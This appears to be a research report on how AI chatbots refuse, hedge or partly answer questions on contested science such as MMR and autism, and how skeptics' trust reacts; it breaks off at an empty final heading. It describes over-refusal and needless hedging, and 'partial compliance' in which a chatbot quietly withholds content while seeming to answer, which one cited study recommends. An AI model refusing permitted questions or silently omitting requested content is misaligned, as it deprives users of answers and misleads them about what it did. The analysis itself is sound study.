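# Chatbot refusals on contested science and trust among skeptics

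## What counts as a refusal, who the skeptics are, and what trust means

People now commonly ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about health and science. The chatbots usually answer questions about vaccines, climate change and similar subjects, but sometimes they decline, hedge, or repeat an official body's statement. People who already distrust scientific and public institutions may interpret those responses differently than others do, and a chatbot may lose their trust by holding back to prevent harm. Few researchers have measured this directly, and most of the evidence comes from general samples of users or from analogy with other settings.

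Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism. (The usual vaccine is MMR, a combined shot against measles, mumps and rubella.) The chatbot could reply in at least five ways, shown here with invented wording.

| Reply | Example | What the parent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | No answer and no reason |
| Explained refusal | "I can't advise on vaccines, because a mistake could harm your child. Please ask a pediatrician." | A reason, but no answer |
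| Hedged answer | "This is a complex issue. Most studies have found no link, but research continues and I am not a doctor." | An answer that sounds shakier than the evidence |
| Appeal to authority | "Health authorities say that MMR does not cause autism." | A conclusion without its grounds |
| Direct answer with evidence | "No. Studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none. The paper that started the worry was fraudulent, and its journal retracted it." | A conclusion and its grounds |

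A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, whether or not it gives a reason. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) use much the same definition in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* and describe refusals as gatekeeping, since company policy determines what the user gets to read. Both the bare and the explained refusal in the table would also be over-refusals, meaning the chatbot declined a request it could have answered without significant harm. Hedging means adding disclaimers, statements of uncertainty or noncommittal wording to an answer.

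Partial compliance, which is harder to spot, is a general or vague answer that withholds the specifics without admitting it. For example, a chatbot asked whether vaccines cause autism might describe how carefully regulators test vaccines and never mention autism. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added this category to an existing list of refusal styles and wrote that it creates "an illusion of compliance". It needs its own name because users can resent the omission only if they notice it, and those who do may resent it more than an open refusal.

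In October 2026, staff at a University of Pennsylvania research center asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered the autism question directly. Asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from papers that had been contradicted by later work or retracted, but then listed none. A rule or a glitch may have caused this, and the user cannot tell which. The test was informal and did not recruit skeptics, but it suggests looking beyond outright refusals. These seem to be rare on such questions (auditors got two refusals to 250 health questions, neither about vaccines, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*), so a skeptic is more likely to get a hedged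 or incomplete answer.

### Three kinds of contested topic

A contested scientific topic is a scientific question that people dispute in public, whether or not researchers still dispute it. How good a chatbot's reply is depends a lot on whether researchers still dispute the question.

**Some questions are settled in research but disputed in public**, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) examined vaccines and autism several times between 2002 and 2012 and never found support for a causal link, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). The committee then reviewed 31 newer studies and reached the same conclusion, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. These studies are observational, because withholding an effective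 vaccine from a control group of children would be unethical. Critics emphasize that the studies are observational. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor interviewed for FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), answers that nobody can prove the absence of an association. Researchers can only keep running related studies until most of the evidence shows none, and Mandell says this vaccine has been studied more than any other potential environmental cause of autism.

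**Some questions are still open in research**, such as what causes autism. A footnote on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page *Autism and Vaccines* reads: "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." A chatbot that expresses uncertainty about the causes is accurate, but it would mislead users if it used the same wording about whether the MMR vaccine is one of them.

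**Disputed over values or policy.** *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), from the US health policy research organization KFF, describes an August 2026 executive order that directs the separation of the MMR vaccines and gives a new federal task force a role in vaccine recommendations. No study can determine who ought to set the childhood schedule, or how much risk a state may ask parents to accept for the sake of other people's children, so a chatbot can reasonably decline to take a side on those questions. But policy disputes tend to include factual claims. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that President Trump publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, while the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had research under way that had not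 yet produced evidence of a link. A chatbot can decline to take a side on the order and still say what the evidence shows about that claim.

Treating a settled question as open produces false balance, where a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one are presented as equally credible. But people also disagree about which questions are settled. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". The same page acknowledges that reviews have found no association for MMR, with a high strength of evidence. Its main argument concerns other vaccines that infants receive in their first year. For the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis shot, it cites a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that called the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. FactCheck.org replies that researchers tested specific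 suspicions as they arose (the preservative thimerosal, aluminum, too many vaccines at once) and found no association each time, even though they have not studied every vaccine on its own. So "does MMR cause autism?" and "do vaccines cause autism?" call for slightly different direct answers, and a careful skeptic may well notice if a chatbot treats them as the same question.

The rewrite also undermines appeals to "health authorities", because the CDC's position is now close to the opposite of the WHO's. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the CDC edited the page again in July 2026 but kept the "not evidence-based" wording.

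### Who counts as a skeptic

A skeptic here is a person who distrusts the institutions that speak for science on a topic or rejects their conclusions. That covers people with very different attitudes. The most useful data on the mix come from the *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (KFF, 2026), for which KFF surveyed a general sample of 2,480 US adults between May 7 and May 31, 2026. KFF asked them to judge four false claims: that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, and that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA.

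Only about 1% of adults were committed believers, who called all four claims true and were definite about at least three. Another 6% called all four true with less certainty. A further 31%, whom KFF calls the "mixed middle", gave a mixture of true and false answers and said "probably" at least half the time. Even among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 45% were in the mixed middle.

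The detailed results published with the poll (KFF, 2026) show the same pattern. Only 4% of adults called the MMR-autism claim definitely true, while 22% called it probably true and 81% were very or somewhat confident that MMR is safe for children. These shares add up to 107%, so at least about 7% of adults lean toward the autism claim but are still confident in the vaccine's safety. They look more like people with a question that nobody has answered to their satisfaction than like opponents of the vaccine.

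The typology is of limited use here because it sorts people by how certain they sound, which only roughly separates the unsure from the committed. Someone who says "probably true" may be impossible to persuade, while someone who says "definitely" may change their mind after one good conversation.

Distrust also has different targets. A person may doubt the research itself, or accept the research and doubt the government agency that summarizes it. KFF reports on its polling dashboard that fewer than half of Democrats and fewer than half of Republicans are confident that federal health agencies make decisions based on science. Since the CDC rewrote its autism page, some of that distrust presumably comes from people who side with the researchers. People may also distrust companies, which is especially relevant to refusals because a company writes the rules behind them.

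None of these necessarily comes with distrust of AI. Gounder reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that in September 2026 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, told an audience that AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor. Someone who shares that view comes to a chatbot hoping for independence from the experts. A refusal, or a reply that refers them back to the experts, would disappoint them in a way it would not disappoint someone who expected little from AI.

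### Trust, and the things that resemble it

Trust means willingness to rely on a source. Pollsters usually ask about it directly. Gallup asked adults who had recently used AI for health information whether they trusted its accuracy, and about one-third said they strongly or somewhat trusted it, according to PBS. A similar question from KFF measured people's confidence in their own judgment instead. KFF asked how confident people were that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots, and 56% were at least somewhat confident. A person who trusts chatbots very little could give the same answer.

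Trustworthiness is whether a source deserves people's trust. Measuring it requires checking the source's answers against the evidence, which an opinion survey can't do. People can trust an unreliable chatbot or distrust a reliable one, so a rise in trust is good only if the chatbot is right.

Satisfaction is a reaction to one answer. Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants rate individual chatbot responses on seven-point scales that included satisfaction, frustration, helpfulness, transparency and willingness to use the system again. Willingness to use it again comes closest to trust, but an annoyed user may come back because the tool is convenient, and a satisfied user may still check the answer with a doctor. Experiments on refusals have mostly collected ratings like these, which don't directly measure trust.

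Legitimacy is the belief that whoever sets the rules has the right to set them and applies them fairly. To measure it, researchers have to ask people whether an AI company should be deciding what they may read about vaccines, and whether it treats a skeptic's question as it treats anyone else's. KFF's question about agencies and science-based decisions partly measures legitimacy for government. Zheng and colleagues asked about the ethical appropriateness and transparency of single responses, but not about the company's right to decide. Perceived slant is the political leaning that readers see in an answer, which researchers measure by asking them. A behavior specification is a company's published document stating how its models should respond, and publishing one is partly a bid for legitimacy.

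### How a refusal could end up changing behavior

The worry about refusals and skeptics is really a claim about a chain of causes:

1. The chatbot gives a response. It declines to discuss MMR and autism, say.
2. The parent infers a motive, which might be caution, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to hide something.
3. The inferred motive raises or lowers the parent's trust in the chatbot.
4. The change spreads to institutions, such as the company, the CDC or the medical profession.
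5. The parent acts: vaccinates, delays, or goes looking for a source that will talk.

There is at least a worked-out theory of how people get from a chatbot's response to a motive behind it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by whether they give no reason or cite a lack of capability, a company rule, or the wrongness of the request. Drawing on older research into how people account for their conduct, it argues that inability puts responsibility on the speaker, a rule puts it on an outside authority, and an ethical objection puts it on the person who asked. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, most of which mainly justified their refusals on ethical grounds. A parent who asked an honest question about MMR and got that kind of refusal would have some reason to feel accused. But the prompts were not questions about vaccines, and the researchers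 coded what the models wrote without measuring how anyone took it. Their suggestion that the stated reason may affect whether users distrust the model is therefore a hypothesis.

Each later step needs its own evidence, and effects shrink along the chain. As an illustration, if each of the four steps passed on half of the effect before it, one-sixteenth of the original effect would reach behavior. A refusal could therefore frustrate people a lot and have almost no effect on whether they get vaccinated.

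A refusal might also change behavior without reducing trust, because the parent still has no answer and gets one from a worse source. Existing distrust probably affects which motive the parent infers from the refusal. If so, an average over a general sample could hide a strong reaction among skeptics.

### Skeptics already use chatbots

This matters because people who doubt vaccines do use chatbots. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 20% of adults used AI tools at least weekly for health information and 41% never did. Of the weekly users, 35% said it was probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used AI for health information. So about 7% of all US adults are weekly users who lean toward the claim, and they make up more than a quarter of everyone who leans toward it.

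The association between AI use and belief in the myth held when KFF controlled for factors like age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship, so it isn't simply that younger people are more likely to do both. But the poll measured use and belief at the same time, so it can't show that chatbots are spreading the myth. Belief could instead lead to use, since parents who already doubt their pediatrician have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot.

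A third factor could also lead people both to use AI for health questions and to believe the myths. Adults without a health care provider they trust were more likely to believe the myths. For the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths, 46% of them did, compared with 24% of adults who had a trusted provider. They also have fewer places to take a question, and PBS lists feeling ignored or dismissed by a provider among the reasons people gave for turning to AI. Social media use is another possible factor. Belief in the autism claim differed more between weekly social media users and people who never used social media for health (37% against 16%) than it did by AI use, and many people presumably use both. KFF does not list having a trusted provider or social media use among the controls in its AI comparison.

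KFF also didn't ask what the chatbots had told people. If the replies resembled the ones Ross got, weekly users who asked about autism had mostly read that the vaccine does not cause it.

The trend over time doesn't show whether chatbots raise belief in the MMR-autism claim. Weekly use of AI for health rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, while belief in the claim barely moved, from 24% in January 2025 to 26%. But even if chatbots caused the entire 15-point gap, a seven-point rise in weekly use would raise belief by only about one point, well inside the poll's three-point margin of error.

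## What chatbots are told to do on disputed science, and how often they refuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for their chatbots that mostly favor answering questions about vaccines and climate change. Chatbots still refuse some requests related to these topics, and auditors have counted how often. The auditors sent prompts to the models without recruiting any users, so they measured what a skeptic is likely to receive but didn't measure how skeptics react.

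### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its behavior specification the Model Spec, and the current version dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the part that matters most for contested science. The model should approach questions objectively, though it can take a side when asked, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

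The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared OpenAI's new Model Spec with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's earlier statements are therefore still a fair guide. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm, and that models should answer sensitive questions without promoting an agenda.

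OpenAI apparently doesn't take its rule against agendas to mean that the model should never contradict anybody. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. In the approved reply, the model writes the paragraph and cites major medical bodies. OpenAI marks "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, noting that models can critique pseudoscientific practices. By the same reasoning, a model that declined to say whether MMR causes autism would be breaking the rules. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, taking the question "Why do doctors hide the link between MMR and autism?" at face value would mean accepting that there is a link and that doctors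 hide it.

However, users can switch objectivity off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, but only an explicit instruction overrides them. OpenAI reasons that a user who wants "a different factual stance" should have to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. So a skeptic could tell ChatGPT to argue from the assumption that vaccines are dangerous and, if no hard rule applied, get a very different answer from the default one. Anyone who saw only a screenshot of the answer would not know about the instruction.

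Anthropic is more explicit than the others about official bodies. In *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to match the evidence even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This rule is useful now that the CDC and the WHO disagree about vaccines and autism, because a model that followed it would weigh the studies behind each position instead of picking an agency. But an overconfident model could contradict an agency that is right, and most users would struggle to tell.

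Askell and Carlsmith use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy, and they count these as a breach of honesty. Anthropic lets Claude decline a request without giving reasons, but Claude must be open that it is declining and can't quietly give a partial answer. The constitution also lists unnecessary disclaimers and poor medical answers given out of excessive caution as faults, and it describes unhelpfulness as "never trivially" safe.

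By default, Claude should not share its opinions on hot-button political issues such as abortion, though it can discuss the arguments. That rule presumably covers vaccine mandates but not the question of whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

Two parts of the constitution would interest someone who suspects Anthropic of protecting itself. The company can give Claude further guidelines on matters such as medical advice, and says it may not publish all of them widely. Claude should also weigh reputational, legal and political harm to Anthropic, among other harms. Askell and Carlsmith add that, beyond avoiding such harm, Claude should not favor the company's interests when deciding how to help people.

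Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are much shorter. They prohibit factually inaccurate outputs that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus". They do not mention climate change. Gemini can comply with the medical rule either by saying directly that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism or by refusing to answer. The guidelines discourage refusal mainly through a general aim to be "maximally helpful".

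Anthropic and Google also differ on what a chatbot should assert. Anthropic wants Claude to follow the evidence, while Google wants Gemini to stay within the consensus. Both standards lead to the same answer on MMR and autism, but they could lead to different ones when new evidence has started to undercut an established view, as can happen early in a pandemic. Google doesn't specify who decides what the consensus is or tie Gemini to any one agency, so the CDC's rewritten page would not by itself change what Gemini may tell a parent.

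### From a rule to an answer

A company turns its written rules into chatbot behavior by training the model, testing the result, and putting other software around the model. Any of these stages can produce refusals that the people who wrote the rules did not intend.

OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every situation. A model can also learn the right behavior for the wrong reason and then misapply it in an unfamiliar case. For example, Askell and Carlsmith write that if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, Claude might generalize this into caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to send every vaccine question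 to a pediatrician could plausibly have a similar effect and make it evasive on other medical questions too.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, and so do little to show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. "Do vaccines cause autism?" is a moderately difficult case, because researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others.

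Refusals may also come from filters separate from the language model. According to Dai and colleagues, ChatGPT appears to send each prompt to the model while a moderation program checks the prompt and the reply for content such as violence, sexual material and self-harm. The user sees the reply only if the program does not flag it. Ordinary vaccine questions have little to do with such content, so this filter probably blocks few of them.

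Businesses that build products on a model can add their own restrictions. Anthropic, for example, lets them instruct Claude to refuse certain questions. An insurer's customer-service bot might decline to answer a vaccine question that Claude would answer elsewhere, and the customer might not know that the bot runs on Claude.

The biggest recent change in how OpenAI's models refuse requests is the move to what the company calls safe completions. Models previously learned to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. Under the new approach, which Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described in August 2025, training rewards the model for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so the safety of the answer matters more than how alarming the question sounds. OpenAI wrote the new style into the Spec in September and predicted "more helpful and transparent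 model responses around safety boundaries" in its release notes.

The October 2025 Spec includes an extreme example of a refusal in which the user learns what the model is withholding and why, and the model offers related help. A user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. The approved reply declines to give instructions for weapons because they could cause real-world harm, then offers to explain how engineers handle remote activation in safe fields such as robotics.

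A safe completion becomes partial compliance if the model doesn't mention what it left out. Most of OpenAI's sample replies do mention it, but ChatGPT's reply to Ross left out the list of papers without saying so. OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and judged against that specification, the missing list looks like a bug.

OpenAI has also tried to cut down on hedging. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", according to its release notes. The notes include no figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

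### How often chatbots refuse

The most relevant count still comes from an audit of five chatbots that Tiller and colleagues ran in February 2025 and published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. BMJ Group reported that the chatbots refused two of 250 health questions. That is 0.8%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

The auditors rated 49.6% of the answers as somewhat or highly problematic, or about 62 problematic answers for every refusal. The 49.6% figure covers all the health topics in the audit, so it does not measure how well the chatbots did on vaccines.

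The audit is also old for this field, because it dates from February 2025. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and several later models from ChatGPT and changed how its models refuse requests. Most of the known changes should have made refusals rarer, but the audit can't establish the current rate.

Dai and colleagues covered many more topics. Of their 421 social issues, 401 were based on research topics from the Pew Research Center and 20 on subjects that China censors heavily online. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about these issues, told each model to repeat each page, and counted the open refusals. They set the test to rerun every two weeks. In September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less often than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which fits OpenAI's stated policy that GPT-5 should refuse fewer requests.

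The auditors asked models to repeat encyclopedia articles, so their method probably overstates how often a parent asking a question would meet a refusal. In its first run, GPT-4.1 declined 166 times, and in 103 of those cases it gave the length of the text as a reason. Without them, 63 refusals remain, or about 2% of the pages. The models also sometimes cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's license allows copying. Neither length nor copyright would come up in a short question about MMR. On the other hand, the headline rate excludes replies that failed to repeat the text without saying so, so it does not capture partial compliance.

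Dai and colleagues questioned whether length was the real reason for the refusals that cited it, because OpenAI's documentation set no such limit and the models repeated many longer texts. A chatbot's stated reason for refusing is generated text like the rest of its output, and it may not describe what caused the refusal. A user who doubts the explanation could be right, even if their own theory about the motive is wrong.

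Current models probably refuse about 1% or fewer of ordinary questions about vaccines. This estimate is based on the BMJ Open audit and the direction of the changes since then. Ross's informal test is consistent with it but far too small to confirm it. At a 1% rate, every million vaccine questions would still produce 10,000 refusals, and a skeptic who got one would have no way of knowing how unusual it was.

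The refusal rate on climate change is harder to estimate because Tiller and colleagues asked about health, and the overall range from the Wikipedia test is for social issues in general. Explaining why the planet is warming carries none of the physical danger that OpenAI's hard rules target, and Google's guidelines don't single the topic out. Refusals are therefore probably at least as rare on climate as on vaccines, though this is an inference from the rules rather than a count of refusals.

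### Where refusals persist

For years, chatbots have treated questions about a false claim differently from requests to help spread it. In exchanges from 2023, ChatGPT answered questions about vaccine conspiracy theories but declined to write false claims about vaccines.

The newer rules would still lead to some refusals of this kind, though the companies set different limits. Google's ban on medical information that conflicts with the consensus seems to cover an article claiming that MMR causes autism, unless the article has an educational or artistic purpose. Anthropic's honesty rules allow Claude to write a persuasive essay on request, since Claude and the user both understand that it isn't stating its own view. Whether Claude should write one against a vaccine depends on how much harm the essay might do.

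OpenAI's October 2025 Spec bars content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group, but allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience. A skeptic who asked for a speech against vaccine mandates would probably get one. If the same person asked for a letter that plays on young mothers' fears to turn them against mandates, the model should decline and offer a version for a broad audience. It should respond the same way to a request for a similar letter in favor of mandates, but the skeptic would not see that refusal.

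OpenAI's rules are stricter for dangerous biology. Its models should confirm, if asked, that the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen. But if someone asks how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger amount, the models should say only "Sorry, I can't help with that." Skeptics who suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should be able to discuss the theory, but detailed questions about how researchers grow or alter viruses come close to what the models should refuse. A refusal may have a good safety reason and still look to these skeptics much like the secrecy they suspected.

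Restrictions on political topics can also block factual questions. Researchers who put nine conspiracy theories to several chatbots found that the guardrails were selective. Gemini refused to discuss election topics, so a user who repeated a false claim about an election got no correction. Google's guidelines contain no rule about elections, and a user could not have found the reason there. Vaccines have also become a partisan subject in the United States, most recently through the August 2026 executive order on the childhood schedule. A broad block on political topics could therefore catch some questions about vaccine safety.

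Refusals can also appear without announcement. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse content about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills by mail. A chatbot can therefore become less willing to discuss a medical topic within weeks, during a political fight over it, though the timing does not show that the bill caused the change. The same could happen with vaccines, and a one-off audit would miss the change.

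## How users react when a chatbot refuses

Users dislike refusals, and they seem to dislike unexplained and moralizing ones most. It is much less clear whether refusals also reduce users' trust in a chatbot. The researchers in this section studied general samples or self-selected users of chatbot websites, and none singled out people who distrust scientific institutions. Very little of the evidence concerns vaccines or climate change, so applying it to those topics relies partly on analogy.

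### Refusals compared with false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people feel when a chatbot that is unsure of an answer refuses or guesses. In February 2026 they showed 599 US adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers prepared in advance. Each participant saw equal numbers of correct and false answers.

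The researchers split the participants into five groups. One group never saw a refusal, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. Two of the four groups that saw refusals got only a sentence like "I'm unable to answer that question." The other two also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. The published averages work out to about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.2 for unexplained refusals. Participants noticed something wrong with the false answers, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them far more satisfying than unexplained refusals.

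This is worrying for vaccine questions, because a parent who gets a refusal about MMR and autism can easily find a website with a definite but false answer. If the parent is like these participants, they will find that answer more satisfying than the refusal, even if it seems a bit doubtful. But the participants rated replies from a single system and couldn't look elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals lead people to worse sources.

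Explanations helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The first result is probably more relevant to vaccines, since chatbots likely refuse ordinary vaccine questions far less often than even two times in 18 (11%).

However, Nahar and colleagues tested only refusals that cited missing or conflicting information, not safety or a company rule. Neither of the tested reasons would be honest for a settled question like MMR and autism. A chatbot that declined to answer because it had "found conflicting information" might annoy the parent less, but it would suggest that the science is still open.

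The researchers also left out polarizing topics such as politics and religion. People may have much more reason to suspect a hidden agenda when a chatbot refuses to answer a question about vaccines than when it refuses an everyday question about finance.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals make people believe a chatbot more when it does answer, as they might if refusing made it look careful. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. They also didn't think it was more confident in those answers.

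### Partial compliance and the user who notices

Zheng and colleagues compared more kinds of reply. Participants read a question and a motive they were asked to imagine having, then saw either a full answer or one of four alternatives. For "How do vaccines work?", the harmless motive was a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are ineffective and harmful. Each participant rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in total. The table shows average ratings out of seven, calculated from the published regression results.

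| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Users reacted much better to partial compliance than to the other alternatives to a full answer. Compared with a full answer, it lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points, while a bare refusal lowered it by almost 3.5. It also added less than half as much frustration. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a general approach for chatbots that can't tell whether a user means harm.

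The transparency ratings are a reason to doubt that recommendation. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason, even though partial compliance, by definition, hides that anything is missing. Presumably, many participants didn't realize how much the chatbot had held back.

On a seven-point scale of how far the chatbot had complied, users rated partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer and a bare refusal 4.2 points below it. The "illusion of compliance" was therefore incomplete, but it still made an evasive reply look fairly open.

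Neither team tested what happens when a suspicious user sees through it. The closest evidence, by analogy, is *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which describes how people responded to manipulative chatbot behavior. Some participants overlooked the behavior because they already trusted AI and had little confidence in their own understanding of it. One was uncomfortable when the chatbot asked an intrusive personal question but didn't call this manipulative. If high trust makes people miss manipulation, low trust might help them notice it, but this evidence comes from only a few participants and doesn't show how distrustful people behave.

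A skeptic could also easily notice the omission by asking again. A parent who asks about autism twice and gets a paragraph about vaccine testing both times may well conclude, correctly, that the chatbot is avoiding the subject. The participants in the experiment saw one prepared reply per question and couldn't follow up, so they had less opportunity than real users to catch the omission.

How much this matters depends on how many people notice the omission and how badly they react. Suppose people who miss it rate their satisfaction with partial compliance at the average of 4.1, while people who notice rate it at 2.1, the same as a bare refusal. Partial compliance would then rate higher on average than an explained refusal (2.8) unless more than about 60% of users noticed. If those who noticed gave it the lowest possible rating, the threshold would fall to about 40%. Among determined skeptics,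 the share who notice could plausibly exceed either threshold.

That calculation probably makes partial compliance look better than it is, because it measures satisfaction with only one reply. Someone who catches a chatbot dodging a question may also doubt what it says next. An explained refusal avoids this risk because the chatbot has admitted that it is withholding something.

A chatbot has no good reason to use partial compliance on the MMR question, because a full answer is harmless and participants liked full answers best. It needs to choose between partial compliance and an open refusal only when some of the details are dangerous, as with methods for growing pathogens.

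### How the wording assigns blame

Research on the wording of refusals began with older chatbots. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about company restrictions. Participants found brief refusals that gave no reason the most frustrating, and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated refusals that diverted them to something else. The sample was small, about 105 people.

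The kind of reason a chatbot gives for refusing seems to matter too. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals such as "I don't have access to real-time data" won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. The rest were losses and ties. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won 4% of the time.

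People elsewhere probably judge refusals less harshly than these numbers suggest. Arena users can often see from the other reply that a model was able to answer, but a parent talking to one chatbot has no second reply to compare. Arena users also chose to test chatbots, and may be less patient with restrictions than most people. Ethical and technical refusals come in response to different kinds of prompts, which could explain some of the gap in how users judge them.

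Voters were more forgiving when the refusal was longer or engaged more closely with the prompt, and when the prompt was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. The tool would have little reason to flag an ordinary question about vaccines, so refusing to answer one belongs in the group that won less often.

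The data from Zheng and colleagues also suggest that people with harmless motives react more negatively to refusals than people with malicious ones. The researchers concluded the opposite, but this looks wrong. In their design, every refusal of a harmless request also counted as a mismatch between motive and response, and their regression estimated the effect of a mismatch separately. With that effect included, people with a harmless motive rated a bare refusal about 0.7 points less satisfying than people with a malicious one did, and an explained refusal about 0.6 points less satisfying. Both groups rated partial compliance the same. The motives were imagined, and the researchers couldn't confirm that participants kept them in mind.

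Users are likely to react badly to a reply that treats an honest question as a bad one, and current chatbots often word their refusals that way. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected with their harmful prompts, 70% cited ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% cited inability. The mix varied a lot by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

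Chatbots have also mostly stopped apologizing when they refuse, though newer models still pass moral judgment. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. Zappavigna (2025) found in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* that chatbot refusals regulated users' morals even when they opened with an apology.

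On the other hand, the newer style is often more useful. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else and 39% provided some alternative help, which the participants in the 2024 studies would probably have liked. The models declined 47% of prompts for specialized advice, the category closest to medical questions, compared with 95% of prompts about violent crime. A safety classifier had labeled all of the prompts unsafe, so these figures don't show how often a parent would get a refusal or a lecture.

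An explanation can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it faults the chatbot or the user. In the table above, even refusals that cite possible harm are rated higher than refusals with no explanation. But "I can't give dosing advice because I can't examine your child" attributes the refusal to the chatbot's limits, while "that would be irresponsible" blames the parent. These experiments did not compare two such refusals of the same vaccine question. More generally, *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which is about AI tools for creative writers, notes that researchers have done little work on how people react to refusals tailored to a particular field.

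### Whether dissatisfied users stop trusting the chatbot

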